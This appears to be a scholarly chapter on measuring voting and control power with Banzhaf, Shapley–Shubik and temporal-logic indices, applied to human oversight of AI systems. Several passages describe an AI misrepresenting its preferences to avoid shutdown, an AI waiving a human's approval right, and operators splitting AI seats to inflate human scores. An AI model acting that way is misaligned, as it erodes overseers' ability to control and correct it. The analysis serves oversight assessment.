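Suppose a human may shut down an AI system. If the human lets it run, the AI chooses to expand its operations or keep them at their present size. This procedure has three outcomes, so its effectivity table contains six simple games, one for each set that includes some but not all of the outcomes. The human's score depends on which game the analyst uses.

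| Set of outcomes | Coalitions that can force it | Human's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Any with the human | 1 | 0 |
| Expand | Only both together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hold | Only both together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expand or hold | Any with the human | 1 | 0 |
| Shutdown or expand | Either alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shutdown or hold | Either alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the AI can rule out expansion by itself, even though it cannot shut itself down. If it chooses to hold, the result is either hold or shutdown, whatever the human does. The human can also rule out expansion by shutting the system down. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index give the same scores in all six games.

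### Averaging over sets of outcomes

An analyst who wants a single score can average the scores in the six rows. With equal weights, the human scores 4/6 = 2/3 and the AI scores 1/3. If only shutdown matters, all the weight goes on the first row and the human scores 1. If only expansion matters, the human scores 1/2. In general, the human's score is 1/2 + w/2, where w is the combined weight of the two rows in which the human decides alone. The analyst chooses the weights based on what they care about, since the rules of the procedure don't determine w, so a report should state the weights next to the score.

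Equal weights look neutral, but the result depends on how finely the analyst describes the outcomes. Suppose the AI can expand in either of two data centres, and the analyst lists these as separate outcomes. There are now four outcomes and 14 sets. The human still decides alone in only two of the 14 games and scores 1/2 in the other twelve, so the average falls to 8/14 = 4/7. If the AI has k options, the human's average is

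2ᵏ⁻¹/(2ᵏ − 1)

which is about 0.5005 for ten options. The human's authority to shut the system down is the same throughout. A developer could also raise the score from 2/3 to 1 by describing "expand" and "hold" as a single outcome, "keep running".

Averaging with equal weights also hides the difference between forcing and blocking. For expansion, the human's power to prevent is 1 and power to initiate is 1/3, as under the consent rule. For the opposite set, "shutdown or hold", these values are swapped. The two powers swap values in the same way within each of the three pairs of opposite sets, so the human's average is 7/9 for both.

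Averaging a power index over several simple games can keep information that a single game loses. In Gibbard's example, Angelina can marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single. Only all three people together can force every outcome, so a score based on that fact alone gives each of them 1/3. Averaging the Shapley–Shubik index over the six sets of one or two outcomes gives Angelina 5/9 and each man 2/9, which reflects her ability to refuse both men.

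Karos and Peters score effectivity functions more systematically. Starting from axioms, they develop a class of power indices that covers both finite and infinite sets of alternatives. They apply the approach to the US legislative system and show that it also works for spatial political games, where players have positions in a space of policies. The average above illustrates the general idea of scoring the whole table and is not their formula.

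In a seminar abstract, the economist Keiding says that extending the Shapley value to effectivity functions first requires settling what counts as a solution of an effectivity function and what additivity means for one. Additivity is the principle behind the transfer axiom.

### Influence when members rank the options

A table of what coalitions can force also omits how a voting rule treats ballots when nobody coordinates. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, describe a hiring committee with three groups of 6, 5 and 3 members, each of which votes as one. They rank five applicants as follows:

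| Group | Votes | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a, d, e, c, b |
| 2 | 5 | b, c, d, e, a |
| 3 | 3 | c, e, d, b, a |

If each group votes sincerely, the winner depends entirely on the rule:

- *Plurality rule* elects the applicant with the most first places, who is a.
- A *runoff* between the two plurality leaders, a and b, elects b by 8 votes to 6.
- The *Copeland rule* elects the applicant who wins the most head-to-head majority votes, who is c.
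- The *Borda rule* gives an applicant one point on each ballot for every applicant ranked lower, and elects d with 34 points to c's 33.

Applicant e could win under *approval voting*, where voters may support as many applicants as they like.

To measure a member's influence under such a rule, Kurz and colleagues ask how sensitive the winner is to that member's ranking:

1. Draw a ranking of the candidates at random for every member.
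2. Replace one member's ranking with a different one, also at random, and check whether the winner changes.
3. Divide the probability of a change by the probability that the same replacement would change the winner if that member were a dictator.

The third step is necessary because even a dictator's ranking does not always matter. With three candidates, there are five other rankings to switch to, and one of them has the same favourite at the top. A dictator's switch therefore changes the winner with probability 4/5. With m candidates, the probability is

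(m! − (m − 1)!)/(m! − 1)

After the division, a member whose ranking never matters scores 0 and a dictator scores 1. With two candidates, the measure equals the Banzhaf measure if all rankings are equally likely and independent. A different assumption, under which members' rankings are correlated, gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

For example, suppose the committee uses the Borda rule with three candidates, and groups 1, 2 and 3 rank them bca, abc and cba. Candidate b wins with 20 points, against 12 for c and 10 for a. Four of the five possible changes to group 1's ranking produce a different winner, as do three of the five to group 2's and none of those to group 3's. Repeating this for all 216 combinations of rankings gives group 1 an influence of 588/864, or about 0.68.

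When three groups with 6, 5 and 3 votes choose between two candidates, any two groups have a majority, so each group has an influence of 1/2. With more candidates, Kurz and colleagues find that each group's influence depends on the voting rule. Each entry lists the three groups' influences in the order above.

| Rule | Influence with three candidates | Influence with five candidates |
|---|---|---|
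| Plurality | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.80, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Plurality with runoff | 0.56, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.38 |
| Copeland | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 |

Under plurality, the largest group's favourite wins unless the other two groups share a favourite, in which case their eight votes decide. With m candidates, two random favourites coincide with probability 1/m, so the largest group's influence is 1 − 1/m. The group therefore approaches dictatorship by this measure as m grows.

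Yet this group cannot force any result under plurality rule, however long the list is, because the other two groups can elect a candidate by agreeing to vote for the same one. The effectivity table for plurality rule is the same for all three groups, since any two can force any result and none can force anything alone. The difference between 0.80 and 0.32 comes from voters supporting their favourites without coordinating.

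Suppose an AI system cast the six votes and two groups of humans cast the other eight. Under plurality rule, anyone who could add options to the list could raise the AI system's influence without changing any votes. The humans could undo this by agreeing on one option beforehand, if they had the time and means.

The voting rule can also change what a member can force. Kurz and colleagues note that a member needs more than half of the votes to be a dictator under plurality rule, but more than two thirds under the Borda rule with three candidates. Suppose a member with 60 of 100 votes ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*. With two points for each first place and one for each second, candidate *a* gets 120 points from this member and *b* gets 60. If everyone else ranks *b* first and *a* last, *b* gets another 80 points and wins with 140. A member with a majority of the votes could therefore lose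 the power to force a choice if the committee switched from plurality to the Borda rule.

### Electing the head of the Monetary Fund

Kurz and colleagues applied their measure to the election of the International Monetary Fund's Managing Director. The 24 members of the Fund's Executive Board elect the director "by a majority of the votes cast", choosing from a shortlist of three when there are too many nominees. The Fund has not said publicly how the board should reach a majority with three candidates, and did not explain when Kurz and colleagues asked. They compared plurality rule, plurality with a runoff, and the Copeland rule. The members can rank three candidates in more than 4.7 × 10¹⁸ combinations, so they estimated the scores by sampling.

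With 16.47 per cent of the votes, the United States has an influence of 0.703 under plurality rule, 0.679 under the Copeland rule and 0.665 with a runoff. The order is reversed for every other board member. China, for example, has its lowest influence under plurality rule, at 0.197, and its highest with a runoff, at 0.221.

A reform that took effect in 2016 raised China's share of the votes from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent and its influence by more than half under all three rules. Saudi Arabia lost about 27 per cent of its influence. Governments had fought over the voting weights for years, but the choice between voting rules, which is left unspecified, makes a bigger difference than the reform did for 20 of the 24 members.

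An influence of 0.703 means that the winner is about 70 per cent as sensitive to the American ranking as it would be if the United States decided alone. The United States still cannot get its candidate elected against united opposition, because the other members have 83.5 per cent of the votes. The figure depends on the assumptions that members vote sincerely and that their rankings are independent. Kurz and colleagues present it as an assessment of the rules and warn against reading it as an estimate of actual influence, which also depends on alliances and economic ties.

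### Scores that depend on the issues

An *issue-based power index* scores members over several issues, each still decided by a yes-or-no vote. For each issue, the analyst ranks the members from most to least enthusiastic and adds them to the supporting coalition in that order. The member whose arrival makes the coalition win is pivotal for that issue. The issues have weights that add up to 1, and a member's score is the total weight of the issues for which that member is pivotal.

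In a parliament where four parties have 49, 17, 17 and 17 seats and a law needs 51 votes, the largest party can pass a law with any other party, and the three small parties can pass one together. The Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index both give the largest party 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

Now suppose there are three equally important issues. The largest party is the most enthusiastic about all of them, and a different small party comes second on each. The largest party joins first but is two votes short, so the next party to join is always pivotal. Each small party therefore scores 1/3, and the largest party scores 0.

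The zero reflects a real weakness in bargaining. A party that badly wants a law needs partners, and the least eager of them can demand concessions. But the score is a poor measure of enforcement power. The rule in the supervisor game gives the supervisor a veto regardless of preferences, yet a supervisor who is always the keenest to act scores 0 and one who is always the most reluctant scores 1.

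If the issues include every order of the members once, with equal weights, the index equals the Shapley–Shubik index. If they instead include one order for each swing, with the coalition's other members joining first and the player with the swing joining next, equal weights give the normalised Banzhaf index. Both lists depend only on the voting rules. When the orders reflect what the members want, as they do in the parliament, the index no longer measures a priori power.

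An issue-based index has the advantage of satisfying an axiom called *no advantageous splitting*. Suppose several new players replace a pivotal player and take that player's place in every order. Formally, a coalition that includes any of the new players is as strong as if it included the original player. The axiom requires the new players' scores to add up to the original player's score and everyone else's scores to stay the same.

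This property and one other are enough to characterise the whole family of indices. The second condition is that, when each issue has a different pivotal player, a player's score depends only on the issue for which that player is pivotal. If every player who is pivotal for several issues is split into one new player per issue, the second condition gives each issue a fixed weight. No advantageous splitting then implies that the original player's score is the sum of the weights of those issues. The axioms do not determine the weights, so the assessor must again choose them.

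The index also resists ordinary splitting, where each new player gets only part of the original's votes. If a coalition loses without the original player and wins with it, one of the new players must complete the majority when they join one after another. So when an operator registers a four-vote AI system as four one-vote systems facing three humans, the AI side keeps a score of 1, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index gives the humans 3/7 together.

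The protection fails if the copies don't join consecutively. Suppose one copy supports a proposal eagerly and joins first, the three humans join next, and the remaining copies join last. The third human then supplies the fourth vote and is pivotal. An operator who can make the copies express different levels of enthusiasm can therefore still make the humans look more powerful than they are.

### Freedom and power over others

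Kurz and colleagues mention that the Banzhaf measure can also be extended by counting how many other winners a member could bring about by changing their ranking. Basteck and Lojkine build a theory on a closely related idea in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (2026). They define a player's *menu* as the set of results the player can obtain by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay fixed.

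In a yes-or-no vote, the menu contains both results if the player is decisive and only one otherwise. Its expected size is therefore 1 plus the probability that the player is decisive. If the other players vote by fair coin flips, the supervisor in the three-player game has a Banzhaf measure of 3/4 and an expected menu size of 1.75.

When outcomes are more complex, different parts of an outcome may matter to different players. Basteck and Lojkine call a player's influence over the part relevant to that player *freedom*, and influence over the parts relevant to others *power over others*. The two coincide in a committee vote, where everyone faces the same outcome, but they can differ when a procedure gives each player something different.

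Suppose three people receive one object each from a, b and c. Under *serial dictatorship*, person 1 chooses first, person 2 chooses from the remaining two objects and person 3 gets the last one, so their own menus contain three, two and one objects. If persons 2 and 3 both rank a first, b second and c third, person 1's choice determines whether person 2 gets a or b. Person 1 therefore has a menu of two results for person 2, as well as a free choice of their own object.

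Under *top trading cycles*, everyone starts with one object and points to the owner of the object they like best. People who form a circle trade and leave, and the others repeat this with the remaining objects. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 start with a, b and c respectively. Person 2 ranks the objects a, c, b, and person 3 ranks them a, b, c.

| Person 1's favourite | What happens | What person 2 gets |
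|---|---|---|
| a | Person 1 keeps a, and persons 2 and 3 swap | c |
| b | Persons 1 and 2 swap | a |
| c | Persons 1 and 3 swap | b |

Person 1 can thus determine which of all three objects person 2 gets.

Basteck and Lojkine show that this trade-off is unavoidable with four or more people. They consider rules whose outcomes cannot be improved for one person without hurting another, and under which no group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Among these rules, only top trading cycles give every person a completely free choice in at least some circumstances, while only serial dictatorship and a slight extension of it ensure that nobody's menu for another person ever contains more than two objects.

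Menus also connect freedom with welfare. Suppose that nobody can gain by misreporting under either of two procedures, and that any result might be a player's favourite. Then the first procedure always serves a player at least as well as the second if and only if its menu for that player always includes everything on the second's menu. A larger menu cannot hurt, because the player gets the best result on it. If the first procedure's menu lacked a result that the second offered, a player who liked that result best would do worse under the first.

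Counting menus avoids one problem with averaging over sets of outcomes. Basteck and Lojkine count two results as one for a player who could never have a reason to prefer either to the other. Splitting "expand" into two data centres therefore cannot enlarge the human's menu if the human is indifferent between them under every possible preference.

Measuring an agent's own freedom separately from its power over others could be useful where people and AI systems share computing time or divide up tasks. For example, a human might have a wide choice of tasks while an AI system largely determines what other people get. The AI system's own freedom is harder to measure, because the analyst must first decide which parts of the result, if any, it has preferences about. Its power over humans is easier to define, since that depends on which results matter to the humans.

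### When changing the result is not the same as choosing it

Basteck and Lojkine consider only *strategy-proof* procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Most voting rules for three or more candidates are not strategy-proof. In the hiring committee, the runoff elects b, whom group 1 likes least. If group 1 had voted for d instead of its favourite, a, the runoff would have been between d and b, and d would have won by 9 votes to 5.

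In *Freedom and Voting Power*, Sher (2018) argues that a player's chance of changing the result is a poor measure of voting power in elections with several candidates. He proposes a measure based on freedom of choice, which agrees with standard measures such as Banzhaf's in yes-or-no elections. With more candidates, the chance of changing the result is only an upper bound on this kind of power. As Basteck and Lojkine describe Sher's later work, the overestimate arises under rules that voters can manipulate.

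A corridor light with a switch at each end shows that a person can be decisive without having control. Moving either switch always changes the light, so each person is decisive in every case. But someone who cannot see the other switch does not know which position turns the light on. If the other switch is equally likely to be up or down, both choices give an even chance of light, so the person has no control over whether the corridor is lit. This problem does not arise in an ordinary yes-or-no vote, because an extra yes can never defeat a proposal.

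Restricting the theory to strategy-proof procedures makes a menu a genuine choice, but it also excludes most voting rules. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, if voters may rank three or more possible winners in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. Menus are therefore better suited to allocation problems, and to votes where preferences follow a restricted pattern, than to general committee decisions.

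Even the shutdown procedure can reward misreporting. Suppose the human sees the AI's choice before deciding whether to shut the system down, which leaves the table of what each can force unchanged. The human likes "hold" best and "expand" least, while the AI likes "expand" best and "shutdown" least. If the AI chooses to expand, the human shuts it down. If it chooses to hold, the human lets it run, so the AI does better by acting as if it preferred to hold. The AI's choice determines whether the result is "hold" or "shutdown", but it cannot get "expand" with either choice.

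## Scoring power in systems that run over many steps

Suppose an engineer and two AI systems, M1 and M2, decide whether to release a software update. On Monday the engineer either keeps a right of final approval or waives it. On Tuesday all three vote simultaneously. If the engineer kept the right, a release needs votes from the engineer and at least one AI system. If the engineer waived it, any two votes are enough.

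An effectivity function can describe this procedure by treating each player's plan for both days as a single choice. But it would describe only the position on Monday morning, and the engineer's position on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday.

### Forcing a result over time

Computer scientists model such processes with a *concurrent game structure*. It consists of players, states, the facts true in each state, the moves open to each player in each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of moves. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) uses these structures to interpret a logic of what coalitions can achieve over time. Pauly's coalition logic is standardly based on the same structures, according to *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026), but its formulas describe only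 what coalitions can achieve in one step.

A *strategy* assigns a move to every possible history of states, as *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) defines it. For a coalition S and a goal g, the formula

⟨⟨S⟩⟩◇g

is true in a state if the members of S have strategies that guarantee that the process reaches g from there, whatever the other players do. The diamond means "eventually". With a square instead, ⟨⟨S⟩⟩□g means that S can keep g true forever.

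Saying that a can force g is stronger than saying that g can happen. Alur and colleagues give the example of a computer whose processors share memory. Engineers had checked that every processor could always eventually read a memory cell, but their formula would also be true if a processor needed all the others to cooperate. The formula with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ is true only if processor a can get access even when the others try to prevent it.

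To check whether S can force g, a program first marks the states where g is true. It then marks every state from which S can force the next state to be marked, and repeats this until it finds no more. For a given formula, the running time is proportional to the size of the structure.

### From the formula to a score

We can turn the formula into a power index by fixing a state and a goal, and calling a coalition winning if the formula is true for it in that state. This gives a simple game whenever the goal is possible but not certain, for the same reasons as with the columns of an effectivity table. In particular, adding members can't make a winning coalition lose, because the original members' strategies guarantee the goal whatever the new members do.

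In the software example, the two AI systems can force a release on Tuesday if the engineer waived the approval, but not if the engineer kept it. They lose on Monday because the engineer can still keep it. The engineer and either AI system can force a release either way, so they win on Monday too. The engineer alone can't force a release in any state.

| State | Coalitions that can force a release | Engineer's Banzhaf measure | Each AI system's |
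|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The engineer with at least one AI system | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, approval kept | The engineer with at least one AI system | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, approval waived | Any two players | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A waiver turns the supervisor game into a three-player majority vote, so the engineer loses the veto in a single move. Monday's score doesn't reflect this risk, because it is based on the engineer making the best possible choice on Monday.

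If M1 made Monday's choice instead, the engineer would score only 1/2 from the start, because M1 and M2 could force a release by waiving the approval and voting yes. The score therefore reflects an AI system's ability to remove a safeguard even before the system uses that ability. An assessment should give the scores in every state where the human's power drops and identify who can move the process there.

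The Banzhaf measure needs a slightly different interpretation in a process with many steps. In a yes-or-no vote, joining the coalition means voting yes, so one coin toss determines both. In a longer process, the toss determines only whether a player joins the coalition or opposes it, and the coalition then plays as well as it can against any opposition. If the three players tossed coins for their moves, they would release the update with probability 7/16, although only 3/8 of coalitions can force a release on Monday.

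With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so scoring the agents takes up to 2ⁿ checks, which is 8 in this example and 1,024 for ten agents. Some checks can be skipped, because any coalition that contains a winning one also wins. Each check finds every state from which the coalition can force the goal, so the same checks give every agent's score in every state. If there are too many coalitions to check, sampling them works here as it does for votes.

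The number of states is often a worse problem. Alur and colleagues point out that it typically grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. A system with 20 yes-or-no variables can have 1,048,576 states.

### Information and compliance

The formula also assumes that every player can see the current state. Suppose a person stands in front of a safe with a four-digit code. Some move opens the safe, so the formula is true and the person scores 1, even if they don't know the code and have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it on the first try. Alur and colleagues also consider players with partial information, and show that checking the formula is then undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it correctly in every case.

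A different approach is to score the information itself. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2011), in *Scientia Potentia Est*, call a group winning if its members could work out a given fact by pooling what they know. In their example, the fact is that a company's stock price will rise:

- M knows that the price will rise if sales are up.
- T knows that the price will rise if the new chief executive has signed a contract.
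- W knows that sales are up and that the chief executive has signed.

W can work out the answer with either M or T, but M and T can't work it out together. W therefore has a Banzhaf measure of 3/4, and M and T have 1/4 each, the same values as in the supervisor game. Ågotnes and colleagues also write a swing as a formula, which is true when the group can work out the fact with the player but not without. Standard software for checking such logics can then count the swings.

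Ågotnes and colleagues prove that an agent can know that somebody, including itself, has a swing only if it already knows the fact in question. W cannot know that its information is so valuable. Ågotnes and colleagues don't see this as a defect, because they intend the index for an outside analyst who wants to find the agents on whom a system depends. It is more troubling for human oversight, because a human who holds the decisive information about a fault may not know that it is decisive, or whom to tell.

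Two years earlier, *Power in Normative Systems* (2009), by the same three authors and Moshe Tennenholtz, had applied the Banzhaf index to compliance with rules. In that paper, a set of agents wins if the system meets its objective when they obey the rules, even if nobody else does. Suppose three AI systems run backups on a network with a capacity of 80 units. M1 uses 60 units and M2 and M3 use 30 each, and a rule forbids backups at noon. The network stays within capacity at noon if M1 complies, or if M2 and M3 both do. M1 has a Banzhaf measure of 3/4 and the others have 1/4 each, so the rule's success depends mainly on whether M1 obeys it.

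Compliance differs from ability because a compliant agent only avoids forbidden moves and doesn't choose the best of those that remain. More compliance can never hurt an objective such as "no overload", but it can hurt one such as "some backup runs at noon", in which case the game is not a simple game. The paper's main complexity result is that computing the indices is #P-complete, as it is for weighted voting.

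### Which parts of a system matter

A power index can also score the parts of a single system. In *Responsibility and verification*, Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021) use the Shapley value to measure how important each part is for meeting a specification. They give an adversary control of some parts and check whether the remaining parts can still guarantee that the system meets the specification. If the adversary takes over the parts one by one in random order, a part's importance is the probability that its takeover is the one that breaks the guarantee.

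One example is a program that repeatedly tests a server. The specification requires that it keep testing forever and get only finitely many wrong answers. With one server, success depends on both the server and the state "ok", where the program may wait before the next test. If the adversary controls "ok", it can wait forever. The server and "ok" each have an importance of 1/2.

Mascle and colleagues then add a backup server. The system now works if "ok" and at least two of three other parts are under control: the first server, the backup and the state "check", where a server is chosen for testing. If "check" and one server are under control, the program can always choose that server. The importance of "ok" is still 1/2, and each of the other three parts has 1/6. An older measure, the *degree of responsibility*, would give all four parts 1/3 when applied to the same winning coalitions, because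 it depends only on the size of the smallest coalition in which a part is critical.

Each part's importance is the same for a specification and for its opposite. The same duality made the consent rule and the trigger rule indistinguishable, and it holds here because the players take turns, so one side always has a winning strategy. Coleman's measures separate the power to prevent from the power to initiate. The state "ok" has a power to prevent of 1, since its failure alone breaks the system, but a power to initiate of only 1/3.

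How hard it is to compute a part's importance depends on the specification. For a goal of the form "reach this state", a program can quickly check whether a given coalition wins, but deciding whether a part has any importance is NP-complete, and computing its importance is #P-complete. For arbitrary specifications in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing runs, even deciding whether a part matters can take doubly exponential time. Mascle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes practical applications essentially impossible, so they study simpler kinds of specification.

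### Votes in layers

Scoring takes much less computation for some processes because they have a regular structure. In a hierarchical vote, voters decide within groups and the groups' results then count as votes at the next level, as in the US Electoral College. If nine people vote in three groups of three, with majority rule at both levels, a voter is decisive within the group with probability 1/2 and the group is decisive with probability 1/2, so the voter's Banzhaf measure is the product, 1/4.

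*Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Greenwald and Goktas, 2024) shows that this multiplication relies on an assumption that earlier writers had not stated. The games must be self-dual, which the paper calls *balanced*, meaning that every split of the voters has exactly one winning side. Suppose instead that there are three teams, each with one human and one AI system. A team approves a proposal only if both members do, and two teams must approve. Multiplying 1/2 by 1/2 again gives 1/4, but this is too high. Each team approves in only one case out of four, so the chance that exactly one of the other two approves is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The correct measure is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16.

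For unbalanced games, Randolph and colleagues give a generalised formula that also uses the number of winning and losing coalitions in every group. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of branches at each level, but not with the total number of voters. They applied the simple multiplication to Slovenia, whose roughly two million voters choose the country's National Council indirectly. A voter in Velenje had about three times the power of a voter in Ljubljana. They treat this game as balanced, but because the council has 40 members, a simple majority rule would need a way to break ties for that to hold.

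The hierarchy speeds up the calculation without changing what the score measures. van den Brink and Steffen (2012) observe that few measures of power in hierarchical organisations account for how decisions are made, and that those few all adapt approaches such as Banzhaf's, so they rest on a simple game. In such a game, the order in which people act affects the score only if it changes which coalitions win. In the software example, the engineer has one more decision to make on Monday than after keeping the approval on Tuesday, but scores 3/4 both times.

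### Agents in an organisation's workflow

*Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) applies power indices to work processes in which AI agents may take over tasks from people. The goal is to measure how much power an agent holds in such a process, so that organisations can audit and control it.

The model represents a process as a *Petri net*, a diagram of places and transitions. A place can hold tokens, which represent resources or conditions, and a transition is an action that removes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. For example, a draft report might be a token in the place "awaiting review", and the action "review" would move it to "ready to publish". Each transition has a list of the agents who can carry it out. One designated arrangement of tokens represents the successful end of the process.

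A coalition wins if its members can between them perform every action in some sequence from the start to the successful end. Marino and colleagues then compute the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, along with two measures of their own. The *usability index* reflects how many actions an agent can perform, with credit for each action divided among all the agents who can perform it. The *gatekeeper index* counts the actions that can happen only after an action the agent can perform, with credit again divided among the agents who can perform that earlier action.

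The four measures were tested on small processes with three agents, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The first two processes have three actions in a row. The third splits into two branches that both have to finish. Scores are listed in the order a₁, a₂, a₃.

| Process | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| All can do the first two actions, only a₁ the third | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |
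| All can do the first action, a₁ and a₂ the second, only a₁ the third | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a₁ and a₂ can do one branch, only a₃ the other | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |

Marino and colleagues find that the voting indices lack nuance because they give the same scores in the first two rows. Equal scores seem right for a measure of control, since in both processes a₁ can do everything alone and nobody can finish without a₁. The gatekeeper index does not reflect this in the first row because no action follows the last one, so being able to perform it adds nothing to the score.

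The third process is the supervisor game again, with a₃ as the supervisor. Suppose a₃ is a human reviewer and a₁ and a₂ are AI systems that write drafts. If the organisation allows a₁ to review as well, a₁ can finish the process alone, and the human and a₂ can still finish it together. The Shapley–Shubik index of a₁ rises from 1/6 to 2/3, while the human's falls from 2/3 to 1/6. The human can still do everything they could do before, but the process can now finish without them. An organisation could run this calculation before giving an AI agent a new permission.

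The workflow definition of a winning coalition is less suitable for measuring a human's power to stop something, because it requires only that the members can complete the process if nobody interferes. Suppose an AI system can publish a finished report, and a human can withdraw it first. The AI system can take the only action needed for publication, so it wins alone and scores 1. The human scores 0 despite having a working veto, because withdrawing the report is not part of any successful sequence. With the formula ⟨⟨S⟩⟩◇published, the AI system could not force publication without the human's cooperation, so each would score 1/2.

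A second version of the model replaces winning and losing with the probability that a coalition succeeds. Marino and colleagues illustrate it with table football, where the ball must pass from defence to midfield to attack and then into the goal. With two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers, the first pass succeeds with probability 0.5, and the second pass and the shot each succeed with probability 0.3, so 4.5 per cent of attacks end in a goal.

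The paper concludes from the voting indices that attackers are the bottleneck. This fits a formation with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, where each attacker has a Shapley–Shubik value of 0.224 and each defender 0.052. It doesn't fit the formation with two defenders, where each defender scores 0.165 and each attacker 0.123. In both formations, the scarcest players score highest.

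The usability index, by contrast, favours defenders in every formation. With one player in each zone, all three players are indispensable and each performs one action, yet their scores are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 from defence to attack. Averaging each player's share of the actions over all runs, including those that stop early, reproduces the published values. The defender has all the actions in a run that stops after one pass, half in one that stops after two and a third in a complete run, for an average of 0.61. Counting only complete runs would give each player 1/3.

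When a second team joins the game, its players can intercept the ball and lower the first team's chance of scoring. The yes-or-no version of the model has no such opposition. But the players' published scores are all positive and add up to about 1 across both teams, so a reader cannot tell from a score alone whether a player helps or hinders a given goal.

Marino and colleagues consider the voting indices unsuitable for real organisations because their computing time grows exponentially. They timed all four measures on the two-team game with 6 to 20 players, and only the voting indices slowed down sharply. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic, because the number of coalitions depends on the number of agents, not the number of tasks, and sampling can handle large numbers of coalitions if each one is quick to check.

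Other limits are harder to remove. None of the test cases includes an AI agent or a real organisation. The model also assumes that agents are committed to the design and act as soon as they can, so a human reviewer who never reads the reports gets the same score as one who reads them all. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may have aims that conflict with the organisation's.

Voting indices work poorly when success depends on complex side effects that the process model does not include. If an AI agent writes and installs software, an analyst can easily mark "installed" as the successful end, but marking "installed without a security flaw" is much harder. A human who can always stop an installation may still have little power to ensure that the software is safe.

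## Checking the score against how people and AI systems behave

A power index assumes that the other players choose at random with equal odds, and that a player affects the result only through their own vote or move. Real committees break both assumptions. Members' opinions make some coalitions common and others nearly impossible, and people without a vote can influence how members vote.

### Indices without preferences or procedure

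In the 1990s, political scientists often used voting weights to compute each government's power in the European Union's Council of Ministers. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, objected that these scores left out what the governments wanted. Germany and the United Kingdom had the same score because they had ten votes each, which Garrett and Tsebelis thought contradicted everything else known about the Council.

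Their main example is a council of seven members with one vote each, where a proposal needs five. There are 21 ways to choose five members, and each member has an index of 1/7. They then place the members on a line from member 1, who wants the least European integration, to member 7, who wants the most. Each member votes for any proposal closer to their own position than the status quo is.

Members 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can then never form a coalition without member 5. If the status quo lies to the left of member 1 or to the right of member 6, any proposal that all five prefer to it also appeals to member 5, and nobody can stop member 5 from voting for it. If the status quo lies between members 1 and 6, those two want to move it in opposite directions, so the five cannot agree on a change.

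Only three five-member coalitions have no gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Garrett and Tsebelis count how often each member belongs to one of them. Members 1 and 7 get 1/15 each, members 2 and 6 get 2/15 each, and members 3, 4 and 5 get 3/15 each.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that, for a measure of influence, any such condition must also apply to the members who vote no. When members 2 to 6 vote yes, members 1 and 7 vote no from opposite ends of the line, which is impossible if everyone votes for the nearer option. Without that coalition, the same count gives 1/10 each to members 1, 2, 6 and 7 and 1/5 each to members 3, 4 and 5, so the members in the middle still score highest.

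The other objection concerns procedure. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that no index can capture the strategic side of European lawmaking, especially shifts in who sets the agenda. They had argued earlier that making proposals that are hard to amend is at least as important as having the final say.

They also asked why four Mediterranean governments would vote as a bloc if doing so cut their combined normalised Banzhaf index from 0.322 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the bloc's absolute Banzhaf measure would be 0.355, while the four governments' separate measures add up to only 0.325. The bloc's share falls because other governments gain influence too, which its members have little reason to mind.

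Felsenthal and Machover defend a priori indices mainly as a way to judge constitutions. Governments fall and alliances shift, so it would be wrong to tailor a voting rule to the preferences of whoever holds office when it is written. Preferences also vary by subject. Britain and Spain, for example, might be far apart on fishing but close on something else. Felsenthal and Machover accept that actual power is worth studying, but want to do so by adding information about preferences to the same model. The a priori score is then a benchmark for how much of a member's power comes from the rule.

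Their argument is at least as strong for a board with AI members. An operator can replace the model behind a seat between meetings, so a rule that protects the humans only while the current model agrees with them protects them very little. But someone deciding whether a particular deployed system is under control also needs to know how that system behaves.

### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, propose a measure of power that can include both preferences and procedure. They ask how the outcome would have changed if one player had acted differently or wanted something slightly different. Suppose three members choose a budget by majority vote, and their ideal levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 0.5. If the middle member wants slightly more, the result rises by the same amount, so that member's power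 is 1. Small changes in what the other two want have no effect, so their power is 0.

That figure describes a single decision. To score a procedure in advance, Napel and Widgrén average the figure over the players' possible preferences or actions. If each player votes yes or no by flipping a fair coin, the average is the Banzhaf measure, apart from a possible scale factor.

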